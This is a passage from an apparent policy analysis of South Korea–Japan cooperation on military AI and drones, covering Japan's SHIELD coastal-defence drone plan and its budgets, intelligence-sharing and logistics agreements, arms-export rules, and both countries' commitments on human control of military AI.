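| Small attack drone III | Ground | Attack ships at long range |
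| Small attack drone II | Ground | Attack ships at medium range |
| Ship-launched drone | Maritime | Attack ships |
| Ship-based small drone | Maritime | Watch the sea and attack ships |
| Small unmanned boat | Ground and Maritime | Attack ships |
| Small underwater vehicle | Ground | Gather information about ships |
| Modular drone | Ground | Scout at short range |
| Small attack drone I | Ground | Attack vehicles at short range |
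| Radar-site defence drone | Air | Protect radar stations from enemy drones and other aerial threats |

The ministry has not published a battle plan, but these tasks suggest how the layers would work together. If an invasion fleet approached one of Japan's south-western islands, underwater vehicles and ship-based drones would help find it. Japan would fire long-range missiles from beyond the reach of the fleet's air defences and could send long-range drones at the same time, so that the fleet faced many targets at once. Medium-range drones and unmanned boats would attack ships that got closer. If troops still came ashore, Japanese soldiers would use modular drones to find the invaders' vehicles and small attack drones to destroy them.

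Much of SHIELD's value would come from making the enemy use up its defences. A warship carries a limited number of interceptor missiles, so each one it fires at a cheap drone leaves one fewer to use against an expensive missile. In August 2025 SpaceWar described SHIELD as a defence for the worst case, in which invaders got past Japan's long-range missiles. A year later the ministry described combining drones with those missiles to stop a fleet earlier and farther away.

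Japan cannot simply copy Ukraine's methods. Small drones that work across a front line a few kilometres wide are of little use against a ship far out at sea, and larger drones cost more. Bad weather would also ground some drones or make them harder to control. Japan's territory stretches about 3,000 km, so the country would have to either spread its drones thinly or move them quickly to the islands where they are needed.

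It is unclear how autonomous the attack drones would be. A soldier flies the modular drone by watching video from its camera. The small attack drones can circle while waiting for a target, but the ministry has not specified whether a person would have to approve each strike. In fiscal 2026, the ministry set aside about 2.3 billion yen to test controlling several kinds of unmanned vehicle at once. If that works, a few operators could direct many machines.

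All the layers need to share information. The ministry calls its communications network a prerequisite for SHIELD, and an enemy would try to jam that network. To keep units working when links fail, the ministry wants networks that can send data by several routes, and AI that runs on equipment at the front. It also wants to allocate radio frequencies automatically, because large numbers of drones can interfere with one another's signals.

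### Two years to build it

The ministry asked for 128.7 billion yen for SHIELD, according to The Diplomat (2025), and received 100.1 billion, or about $640 million. It wants to establish the system in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. The figures below, in billions of yen, show the value of new contracts, which the ministry may pay for over several years.

| Fiscal year | All unmanned systems | SHIELD |
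|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 179 | None |
| 2024 | 115 | None |
| 2025 | 111 | None |
| 2026 | 277 | 100.1 |
| 2027 (request) | No total yet | No separate amount |

The current five-year plan provides 1 trillion yen for unmanned systems. Japan budgeted about 682 billion yen for the first four years, leaving almost a third of the money for the final year. In its 2027 request, the ministry listed several of SHIELD's drones without naming SHIELD. It asked for 36.3 billion yen for small attack drones and 7.6 billion yen for drones that intercept other drones, but gave no price for the ship-launched attack drone.

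Naval News' *Japan's Record FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the ministry deliberately left about 160 items without prices and will set the amounts only after the government revises the security documents. The budget request is therefore a more reliable guide to what the ministry wants than to how much it will buy.

By March 2026, the ministry had signed a contract to mass-produce the smallest attack drone, but had contracted only for trials of the unmanned boats. SHIELD will therefore probably begin with a few types of drone in service and others still on order or under test.

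To save time, the ministry planned to buy existing aircraft and boats, mostly from foreign manufacturers, according to Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). For its small ship-based drone, it chose the V-BAT from the American company Shield AI, whose name is unrelated to the plan's. The V-BAT takes off vertically, so a patrol ship can use it without a runway. Each aircraft costs about 600 million yen, and the ministry expects the programme to cost 38.8 billion yen over its lifetime, according to drone.jp.

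### Large drones and the next fighter

Japan's most expensive unmanned purchase is a large surveillance aircraft, the American MQ-9B SeaGuardian. The MSDF has been trialling it since 2023 and wants it to watch the Pacific side of Japan, where Chinese aircraft carriers have become more active. The ministry's 2027 request includes 17 aircraft for 292.2 billion yen, or about 17 billion each. That is almost four-fifths of the total priced so far in the request's chapter on unmanned systems.

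The largest confirmed sum so far is for the SeaGuardian, a type of aircraft that existed long before the war in Ukraine. This does not fit well with the talk of cheap, expendable drones. A SeaGuardian can stay in the air far longer and see much farther than a small drone, but Japan could not sustain many losses of them in a war. The balance of spending may change when the ministry prices its attack drones.

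Japan is also working on a drone to accompany the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy. In fiscal 2026 the ministry provided 4.8 billion yen for concept design, the stage at which engineers decide what the aircraft should do and roughly how to build it. The ministry wants the drone to use AI to assess its surroundings, fly itself and decide how to act. It would also be able to deceive enemy sensors and jam radars.

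The ministry has requested 9.7 billion yen for 2027, plus an amount still to be set, to begin full-scale research and development of the drone, compared with 234 billion yen for the fighter itself. The drone would have more autonomy than most of Japan's other unmanned systems, but it is among the furthest from service. South Korea is ahead for now because it already has a prototype, the pilotless jet LOWUS.

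The ministry is researching a ground vehicle that can cross rough country with the help of AI and of drones that scout the route. It could carry supplies, look for the enemy or support troops in combat. The 2026 budget provided 4.1 billion yen for this research, and the ministry requested another 9.5 billion in 2027 to develop a small general-purpose ground vehicle.

The ministry wants to give unmanned underwater vehicles interchangeable modules for searching, attacking and communicating. It has also proposed a module for launching long-range missiles and a way to recharge the vehicles underwater. These are all research projects, and most have no price yet. The vehicles would need considerable autonomy because radio waves barely travel through seawater, but a person could still give the order to fire before a vehicle dived or when it came up to communicate.

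### AI for commanders

The most consequential command project is a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, which has directed the land, sea and air forces together since March 2025. The system would combine data from many sources, show commanders what is happening and help them select targets. According to the ministry's March slides, AI would also predict how a battle might develop and recommend which forces to use and when.

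The ministry's plans refer to Delta, a Ukrainian system in which a user can enter a target by touching a screen and the software assigns a suitable weapon. Japan's version would support commanders without replacing them. But a commander under attack may have only seconds to question a recommendation and will be tempted to accept it if the software has usually been right.

The ministry wants this system quickly and plans to build it on existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese alternatives. Officials said they were considering American AI, Japanese AI or a combination, according to Fortune (2026). The system had no price in August 2026.

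A related project, the "AI Orchestrator", would manage several AI models and choose among them based on how difficult and how secret a task is. For example, it might send a public document to a commercial model for translation, but send a secret satellite image only to a model that Japan fully controls. The ministry presents this as a way to use several companies' AI without giving up control over its data. To succeed, the software would have to classify each task correctly, because a single mistake could send a secret to the wrong model.

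Japan has spent more on the computing behind these projects. The 2026 budget included 67.6 billion yen for a defence ministry cloud and 18.1 billion for regional centres that could keep processing data if they lost contact with Tokyo. The Ground SDF received 2.5 billion for an AI platform on a closed network. The ministry wants to combine its own servers with commercial services, and plans a "sovereign" cloud for its most sensitive data. By March 2026 it had signed a contract for the outline design of the overall cloud, so most construction was still to come.

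### Surveillance and supplies

Some of the ministry's AI projects are less ambitious and could be useful sooner. It wants to add image recognition to the cameras on its ships, which would help crews spot other vessels and might reduce the number of people needed on watch. As with South Korea's border cameras, people would still decide how to respond.

In 2026 the ministry set aside 4.5 billion yen for AI that continuously collects news and social-media posts and helps judge whether they are true. It also spends about 3 billion yen a year on forecasting services that look for signs of military activity. For the longer term, it wants to study a satellite that would use AI in orbit to combine information from other satellites and send it directly to weapons such as long-range missiles. Processing data in space could save time when the target is a moving ship, whose position soon goes out of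 date.

Logistics gets much less money. The ministry requested 300 million yen, plus an amount still to be set, for software that predicts which supplies units will need. It also wants to study cargo ships that navigate automatically, because Japan may run short of civilian sailors as well as soldiers. Neither project involves a decision to attack. The supply software may be one of the easiest projects to test, since officials can compare its forecasts with what units later order.

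### A small drone industry

Japan relies on foreign suppliers largely because its small-drone industry is weak. It does have some manufacturers, such as Terra Drone, which is supplying the ministry with 300 small drones, according to Nishanth P and Sankar (2026) in *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities*. But those drones are for training, and 300 is far fewer than the 52,000 unmanned systems in the draft plan.

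The government's August 2026 defence white paper called for a stronger defence industry as Japan adapted to drones and AI, according to ABC News' *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare* (2026). To share more of the companies' risk, the ministry proposed in the 2027 request to fund start-ups, let units test several companies' products early, and invest public money in funds that support defence technology. It also wants the state to own some factories that civilian customers alone could not keep open, and to pay private companies to run them.

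The most promising proposal for SHIELD is a low-cost attack drone made with civilian parts and manufacturing methods, which companies could produce quickly in large numbers. Its success will depend on the size of orders, because a manufacturer will hesitate to build a large production line for a few hundred drones a year. The number of drones in the new spending plan may therefore matter more to industry than any single subsidy. Using civilian parts could also leave Japan with the dependence on China that South Korea is trying to end.

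Japan can train with foreign drones while its own industry grows, but in a long war it would need replacements and software updates from abroad. The ministry accepts this risk for now. Foreign command software may be a greater danger, because once officers and weapons depend on it, replacing it is much harder than buying a different drone.

### Universities and military research

Japan also has trouble getting help from its universities. After the Second World War, many Japanese scientists resolved never to work for the military again. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, adopted statements against military research in 1950 and 1967. In 2017 it reaffirmed them and criticised a new defence ministry grant programme because the government might interfere too much in the research.

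The ministry still offers the grants, with a budget of 12.9 billion yen in 2026. It says they support basic research that could also have civilian uses. In its 2027 request, it proposed secure centres for defence research inside universities and national laboratories. These would let researchers work with sensitive information, but the secrecy might increase academics' resistance, since they normally want to publish their results.

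Critics see these plans as a return to what the postwar scientists rejected. Shimbun Akahata (2026) accused the government of stepping up the "military mobilisation" of universities. It is the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes most of Japan's military expansion. The ministry's proposals do little to answer researchers who object in principle, and more money will not persuade them. The proposals are more likely to attract scientists who have no such objection but lack funds.

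### What Japan could offer a partner

Japan's main strengths are in sensors and maritime systems. The ministry is funding research into diamond semiconductors, which tolerate heat well and could make radars more powerful. It is also studying a magnetic sensor small enough for a drone to carry when looking for submarines. This research, along with Japan's underwater vehicles and maritime surveillance, could interest South Korea, which also has to watch for North Korean submarines. Most of this work is at an early stage, so a partner would be joining research rather than buying a finished product.

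Japan also has experience developing weapons with other countries, including the fighter with Britain and Italy and a missile interceptor with the United States. In July 2025 it took part in trials of autonomous maritime systems with Australia, Britain and the United States. However, these partnerships use engineers and money that Japan could otherwise put into other projects.

Japan's biggest gaps are the ability to make cheap drones quickly and data from real combat. The ministry's slides cite an estimate that Ukraine had collected 2 million hours of drone video by late 2024, and Japan has nothing comparable. South Korea could help with manufacturing, but not with combat data. A joint project would have to compete with both governments' plans to build their own industries.

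## What could the two countries share or build, and which agreements would that need?

South Korea and Japan could do much more together under existing rules than the ministers promised in Yokosuka. GSOMIA already protects the secrets they share, and Japan's export rules allow joint development with a foreign partner. However, they have no agreement on transferring defence equipment and no Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA), which would let their militaries supply each other with fuel, food, transport and similar support. An unarmed project could go ahead without either, but the governments would have to settle more questions case by case.

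### From talking to building

Cooperation on AI and unmanned systems could range from conversation to a shared production line:

| Form | What it requires in law | What it requires in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views on policy | No new agreement, if officials keep to open material | Very little, since either side can stop at any time |
| Sharing test data | GSOMIA, if the data is secret | Confidence that the partner will protect the data and keep to the agreed use |
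| Agreeing technical standards | No treaty, but GSOMIA for any secret details | Willingness to show how one's systems communicate |
| Joint research | A project agreement and export approval for defence technology | A settlement on who owns the results and may sell them |
| Joint production or purchase | Contracts, money from both parliaments and usually export approvals | Confidence that the partner will keep paying for years |

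Test data is sensitive because it can reveal a system's weaknesses. If the MSDF told the South Korean navy the wave height at which its unmanned boats lose their radio link, South Korean engineers could avoid the same fault. But anyone who obtained the records would also know in what weather to attack. Governments therefore tend to share successful test results more readily than failures, although the failures are often more useful.

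A technical standard could be as simple as a common format for drones to report their position, which would let a South Korean ship display a Japanese drone's position on its screen. The two navies have some practice at this, since their ships exchanged data electronically during the June rescue drill. Writing a standard costs little, but changing it is expensive once manufacturers have built equipment around it.

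Deeper cooperation is not always legally harder. The two governments could jointly order the same American drone without sending each other any technology, but a modest research project might need export approval for a single sensor.

### GSOMIA covers more than missile intelligence

South Korea and Japan had expected to sign GSOMIA in 2012, but Seoul postponed it because of opposition at home, according to Lincoln Daily News' *South Korea, Japan agree intelligence-sharing on North Korea threat* (2016). They signed it in Seoul on 23 November 2016, when North Korea was testing missiles more often. The pact was still unpopular in South Korea, where 59% of respondents opposed it in a Gallup Korea survey cited in IBTimes UK's *South Korea and Japan agree to share military intelligence*.

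The *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, in the official English text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers any defence-related information that the two governments' designated agencies produce or hold and that needs protection for national security. The information may be spoken, written, visual or electronic, or take the form of equipment or technology. The definition is not limited to information about North Korea. The pact provides for two levels of classification, secret and confidential, and has no level for top secret material. Drone footage or a prototype sensor could qualify if the sender classified it at either level.

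GSOMIA governs how each country handles information it receives from the other, but does not oblige either to share anything. The receiver needs the sender's written approval before using the information for a new purpose or passing it to a third country. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see it, and the receiving government must inspect any contractor that handles it. The receiver must return or destroy information it no longer needs.

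The Japan Times (2016) quoted a Japanese government source who expected most South Korean information to become "specially designated secrets", which Japanese law protects strictly. This protection should reassure Seoul but would also make it harder for small Japanese software firms to work with South Korean data.

GSOMIA renews automatically every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice, so South Korea had to decide in August 2019 whether to leave that November. It suspended its notice at the last moment, and Yoon's government fully restored the pact in 2023. An AI project that needed fresh data for five years would therefore depend on a pact that either government could end at each yearly renewal. Data already sent would stay protected after the pact ended, so a new dispute would put the supply of new data at greater risk than the secrecy of existing data.

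### Missile warnings through the United States

Before GSOMIA, South Korea and Japan could share secret information through the United States under the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement*, which the three countries' defence ministries signed in December 2014. To share information with Japan, South Korea gave it to the US Department of Defense, which marked it with an equivalent US classification and passed it on. Japan then protected it under its own agreement with the United States. Japanese information reached South Korea the same way. The arrangement is not legally binding and covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats.

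The later real-time missile-warning link also runs through the United States, on the platform in Hawaii. Warning data typically includes a missile's launch point, path and probable landing point. A missile with a range of several hundred kilometres lands within minutes. Officials have no time to decide whether to release each report, so the governments have to agree beforehand what the computers may pass on.

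The link is good evidence that South Korea and Japan can share sensitive data automatically when the purpose is narrow and both benefit. But the arrangement is about North Korean missiles, so the ministries would need another channel or new terms to share photographs of fishing boats or records of drone tests. Using the Hawaii platform for this would also require American consent.

### Why South Korea has not signed an ACSA

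An acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) gives two militaries standing terms for requesting and repaying supplies, so they don't have to negotiate each delivery separately. Such a pact would cover food, fuel, transport and ammunition, according to *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026). South Korea and Japan discussed one in 2012 but gave up after a fierce public backlash in South Korea, where people feared that it would open the way for Japan's Self-Defense Forces to enter the country.

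Japan has military logistics support agreements with the United States, Australia, Britain and India, among others, and pressed for one with South Korea throughout the spring of 2026. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Tokyo hoped for progress after vice ministers from both countries met in Seoul on 7 May. The next day a South Korean defence official said Seoul was not considering a pact, according to IANS's *South Korea not considering military logistics support pact with Japan* (2026). At the end of May, after discussing the idea with Japan in Singapore, Ahn said it required "understanding and persuasion" of citizens in both countries, according to Reuters' *South Korea, Japan discuss military-logistics support deal, Seoul says* (2026).

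At a press conference on 8 June marking his first year in office, President Lee said he had told Takaichi that an ACSA was practically necessary but that public sentiment made it difficult to conclude. It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the need, according to Jiji Press' *S. Korean President Mentions Need for ACSA with Japan*. He also said that deeper military ties required a "sincere" apology for the colonial past, according to Ji (2026), in *South Korea President Lee calls for fundamental fixes after ballot fiasco*. Japanese prime ministers have apologised for colonial rule before, so Lee's condition depends on what South Koreans would accept as sincere, which diplomats cannot settle by drafting a treaty.

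Japan raised an acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) again when Koizumi visited Seoul later that month, according to Jeon (2026) in *S. Korea-Japan defense ties deepen, but ACSA gap persists*. South Korea's defence ministry repeated that it was not reviewing such an agreement. Jeon describes an ACSA as the widely accepted upper limit of the two countries' military ties.

An ACSA normally sets terms for supplies and does not by itself allow foreign forces into a country, so signing one would not be enough to bring Japanese troops into South Korea, as opponents fear. But it would make Japanese forces near Korea easier to sustain in a war, so opponents are right to see it as more than an administrative arrangement. Lee might find it easier to defend a version limited to food, fuel and transport for rescues and disaster relief than one that included ammunition.

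The two militaries can help each other without an ACSA, as Japan did when it refuelled the Black Eagles in January, but they have no standing arrangement for doing so. Yu reports that South Korea's defence ministry said in June that it had not decided to make such stops regular.

### No equipment transfer agreement

In April 2026, Japan had equipment and technology transfer agreements with 17 countries, but not with South Korea. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) lists all 17. They include close partners such as the United States, Britain and Australia, but also Mongolia and Bangladesh, so a country does not need to be Japan's military ally to have such an agreement. The agreements require the recipient to use Japanese equipment in keeping with the UN Charter.

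The missing agreement became more important on 21 April 2026, when Takaichi's government changed Japan's arms-export rules. Until then Japan had generally exported finished military equipment only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. It now allows exports of all kinds in principle, including fighters and submarines, but only countries with a transfer agreement can buy finished arms. For South Korea, the change is mixed:

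| What South Korea might receive from Japan | Old rules | Rules since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed equipment for the five permitted uses | Possible | Possible |
| Other unarmed equipment | Generally not | Possible |
| Armed equipment for the five permitted uses | Possible | Not without a transfer agreement |
| Other finished arms | Generally not | Not without a transfer agreement |
| Parts | Possible | Possible |
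| Equipment that the two countries develop together | Possible | Possible |

"Possible" means only that Japan may approve an export after examining the case. For an armed minesweeper, the new rules are stricter towards South Korea than the old ones were. The main gain is in unarmed equipment outside the five uses, such as a drone that carries radio relays.

The exception for joint development could be the most useful part of Japan's arms export rules for the two ministries. The *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles* (2014) from Japan's National Security Council, as amended in April 2026, count joint research as joint development and also cover technical information for a feasibility study. Under these rules, South Korea could receive an armed drone it had helped Japan develop, but could not buy the same drone finished from Japan. The two governments would probably still want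 a transfer agreement before spending much on a joint weapon, because it would settle in advance how each side could use and resell the technology.

Japan's rules may soon change again. In November 2026 the government was considering new provisions on research and development intended for export, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which cites the Asahi Shimbun. These could favour joint projects, but Japan would still need the missing agreement with South Korea. In June the two ministers agreed only to discuss equipment cooperation in light of Japan's new policy, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi* (2026).

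In February 2026 South Korea signed a secrecy pact with Canada that also creates a legal framework for closer defence cooperation, according to the American Society of International Law. South Korea has had a secrecy pact with Japan for ten years, but that pact has not led to a joint equipment programme.

### An example: finding people in the water

The following invented project illustrates how the rules would work. The South Korean navy and the MSDF want a small unmanned vessel to search for shipwreck survivors. Its cameras would film the sea while AI software looked for people and alerted a crewed ship to pick them up.

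A swimmer's head is small and easy to confuse with a buoy or a patch of foam, so the software would need many labelled pictures taken in different light and sea conditions. Both navies could contribute footage from their helicopters and ships, which would provide more variety than either has alone.

Pictures of dummies floating in a harbour would probably not be secret, so the navies could exchange them without using GSOMIA. Film from a warship's best camera might reveal how far the ship can see, and GSOMIA would cover it once the sender had classified it. If the South Korean navy sent such film for rescue software, the MSDF would need written approval to use it to train software that finds submarine periscopes. The navies could avoid much of the classification and approval work by removing locations and blurring the pictures, as long as swimmers remained visible.

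**Software.** The finished AI model would be harder to fit into GSOMIA, which requires the receiver to mark any document or medium it produces that contains the sender's secrets. The 2016 agreement does not specify whether a trained model contains the pictures used to train it. A cautious government would treat the model as secret too, since it may have memorised some of the pictures. If South Korea later asked for its pictures back, Japan could delete the files, but the model would still retain what it had learned from them. To remove that reliably, Japan would have to retrain the model without them.

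The ministries could settle this without a new treaty, because GSOMIA allows them to add implementing arrangements. They could also let each navy train a copy of the model on its own computers and exchange only the resulting changes to the model's numerical settings. Neither navy would then have to share its pictures, although the settings can still reveal something about them.

GSOMIA protects existing patents and copyrights but does not cover who would own a jointly trained model, who could update it, or who would be responsible if it missed a survivor. The navies would need a project agreement to settle these questions, and Japan would need to approve any export of defence technology in the software.

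South Korea and Japan have no acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) setting standing terms for their navies to refuel each other's vessels. If the vessel ran low on fuel during an exercise between Jeju and Japan's Goto Islands, with only a ship from the other navy nearby, the two sides could arrange a single delivery, as they did for the Black Eagles. But a dispute could stop it, as one did in November 2025. The simplest solution would be for each navy to bring its own fuel, which would work for a small vessel in a planned drill but would be inconvenient in a long search.

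**Hardware.** A South Korean shipyard might build the hull and a Japanese company the camera. Under Japan's rules the camera would count as a part, which Japan may send to any suitable recipient. Japan could also supply the whole vessel, because an unarmed rescue craft does not count as arms under its law. The old rules would have allowed this too, since rescue was one of the five permitted uses. The lack of a transfer agreement would not block the project, though Japan would examine each export and might want a say over resale.

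This would change if the navies later put a gun on the vessel. As a development partner, South Korea could still receive the armed version. But under Japan's rules, other countries could receive it only if they had a transfer agreement with Japan. Poland, an important customer for South Korean arms makers, does not have one.

### Competing for the same buyers

A South Korean company that puts a Japanese sensor in its product may have to ask Tokyo before selling it abroad, and Tokyo might be backing a rival bid. Such restrictions would be costly for South Korea, which wants to be among the world's four largest arms exporters by 2030, according to IISS's *South Korea as a Rising Defence Exporter* (2025).

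South Korea and Japan are already competing for arms exports. On 18 April 2026 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries won a $7 billion contract to supply frigates to Australia, beating two South Korean shipbuilders, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Japan's arms export revival sets up showdown with Korea* (2026). Indonesia, a partner in South Korea's KF-21 fighter, has reportedly formed a working group with Japan to discuss buying Japanese submarines. Indonesia ordered three South Korean submarines seven years ago but has not gone ahead with the order. Four of South Korea's largest arms markets, Australia, Malaysia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, also have transfer agreements with Japan.

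Yang Seungyun, an analyst at a South Korean securities firm, expects the two countries to compete mainly in aircraft, naval vessels and missiles (The Asia Business Daily, *Is the Korea-Japan Arms Race Beginning?*). Pajon (2026), writing for the French research institute Ifri, attributes Japan's new export strategy partly to its shrinking home market. Each government will therefore hesitate to share knowledge that could help the other's companies win the next contract.

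Supporters of joint work reply that sharing costs could make both countries' products more competitive. As an invented example, suppose the rescue vessel cost 10 billion yen to develop and each navy wanted 20. If one navy developed it alone, development would add 500 million yen to the cost of each vessel. If the two worked together and their disagreements raised the total to 13 billion, it would add 325 million to each of the 40 vessels. A joint project could therefore be less efficient and still cost each navy less than working alone, but the saving would disappear if the navies insisted on different designs or one of them withdrew.

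The two countries could also benefit from using common parts. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology Transfer System* (2026) argues that countries with the same equipment can supply each other with components. South Korea and Japan are close enough for parts to cross the sea in a day or two. Both also want to depend less on Chinese components, and a combined order for motors or batteries would give a manufacturer more reason to build a factory outside China. But using common parts in small drones would conflict with Ahn's promise that their components will be entirely South Korean.

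*Japan's F-2 Fighter and the Challenge of Co-Developing Defense Capabilities*, an opinion article in The Geopolitics, makes a more cautious case for cooperation, based on the fighter that Japan developed with the United States. It argues that the F-2 failed as a model for cooperation because decision-making was unequal, the United States limited exports and the work was divided on political grounds. South Korea and Japan are more evenly matched, so neither could dictate terms as easily. The article recommends avoiding prestigious weapons and starting with shared sensors, maritime surveillance drones and unmanned systems that hunt submarines.

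That advice fits the legal position, since Japan can export unarmed systems and parts to South Korea without a transfer agreement. It is less convincing politically, because even civilian technology can become a security dispute between the two countries. In 2024, after a data leak, Japan's government pressed the company that runs LINE, a popular messaging app, to review its ties with its South Korean shareholder Naver. International Policy Digest concludes from this that the two countries should build "compartmentalized trust" instead of trying to integrate their AI systems fully. For the two defence ministries, that would mean choosing a project small enough for each to share its part without opening the rest of its networks.

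## Which limits on military AI have the two countries accepted?

South Korea and Japan have accepted limits on military AI mostly in political texts that neither is legally obliged to follow. The binding limits come from older treaties that apply to weapons of every kind. Ahn and Koizumi attached no safety, legal or ethical condition to AI in their January statement. In its one sentence on technology, they listed fields to discuss and did not mention human control, testing or the law of war.

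### The law that already applies

Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before striking. Article 36 also requires each country to check whether using any new weapon it develops or buys would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

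These duties cover AI-guided drones as well as rifles. However, no outside body inspects the reviews, and governments do not have to publish them. The protocol also predates modern AI, so it does not specify how much of the decision to attack must be made by a person. Governments have tried to settle this in newer texts.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

South Korea has done more than Japan to organise the international debate. It co-hosted the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI with the Netherlands in The Hague in 2023, and held the second in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states, including South Korea, Japan and the United States, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint for Action. They agreed that humans should stay appropriately involved in military AI, including through judgement and control over the use of force, and should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

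The third summit opened in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 February 2026, five days after the Yokosuka meeting. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 states that have endorsed the outcome. South Korea and Japan are on the list. Their ally the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul document, is not, and neither is China.

Under *Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026), software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much a person should do depends on the situation, the technology and human weaknesses such as fatigue. States should test a system for defined uses, review its legality, train its operators, and keep records that investigators can examine after an accident. Endorsing states also acknowledged that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

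The new text is more practical than the Seoul Blueprint but omits the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons. Its advice on human judgement concerns decision-support software, and it leaves autonomous weapons to separate talks in Geneva. In much of the text, states are only "invited" to act or to "consider" acting.

The A Coruña text could still be useful to the two defence ministries. REAIM recommends that states share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and visit each other's research centres. South Korean and Japanese officials could do all of this without exchanging secret data or agreeing to build anything.

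Both countries had also endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by November 2023. Its measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and testing throughout a system's life. States should also be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching a system off. An operator who has lost radio contact with a drone cannot switch it off, so the drone would need to stop by itself.

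| Text | South Korea | Japan | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Party | Party | Yes |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Geneva elements on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | No |

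### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

In December 2023 South Korea and Japan voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed a later resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. South Korea and Japan probably voted for it too, since so few states dissented. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign for a treaty, the Assembly used the later resolution to call on states to finish the Geneva group's work "with a view to future negotiation". Both resolutions are recommendations.

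South Korea and the Netherlands have also led the UN's work on military AI in general. Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, thanked them for this in a statement at a meeting in Geneva in June 2026 (Ichikawa, 2026).

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At the treaty's 2021 review, Japan and the United States were among the countries that prevented progress towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

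In 2023 South Korea and Japan joined the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would ban weapons that armed forces could not use without breaking existing law, and regulate the rest. The two governments therefore shared a written position on autonomous weapons almost three years before their defence ministers agreed to discuss unmanned systems.

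A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement might contain, and adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. At a meeting days later, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised what the experts had agreed on: a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

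Other delegates at that meeting were less satisfied. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. France listed issues the experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change the terms of its own mission.

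The treaty's members held their next review conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). South Korea and Japan therefore took on no new legal duty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia. Campaigners also blamed the United States.

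### How Japan reviews AI-enabled equipment

Japan has gone further than South Korea in turning principles into a procedure. In June 2025, a year after its first AI policy, the defence ministry published guidelines for using AI responsibly in the research and development of defence equipment. They set out a review in three steps:

1. **Classification.** Officials decide whether the equipment is high or low risk by asking how the AI's output affects the use of destructive force. Software that picks a missile's target would be high risk, while software that forecasts demand for spare parts would be low risk.
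2. **Legal and policy review.** For high-risk equipment, officials check whether forces could use it in accordance with international and Japanese law. They also check that it is not a fully autonomous lethal weapon operating without human involvement. The ministry does not allow development of such a weapon.
3. **Technical review.** Reviewers examine whether the design lets people control the system and makes clear who is responsible for it. They also look at bias, reliability, safety and whether others can verify how the system works.

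If a company proposed a drone that recognises landing craft and recommends which to attack, for example, officials would probably classify it as high risk. In the legal and policy review, they would ask who approves the strike. The technical reviewers might then ask how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a landing craft, and whether the operator's screen shows how certain each identification is.

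The order is sensible because it can stop an unacceptable weapon before the ministry spends much on it. But the ministry reviews its own projects and can rewrite the guidelines without asking parliament. The guidelines also concern research and development, whereas Japan plans to buy many of its first coastal-defence drones ready-made from abroad. Article 36 would still require a legal review of those purchases, but not the technical one.

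A joint project with South Korea would involve research and development, so Japanese officials would have reason to apply their guidelines to it. The South Korean partner might then have to supply test results, which could be secret, before Japan approved its share of the work.

### South Korea's defence exemption

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, eight days before the Yokosuka meeting. The law sets duties for companies that supply AI, with stricter ones for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

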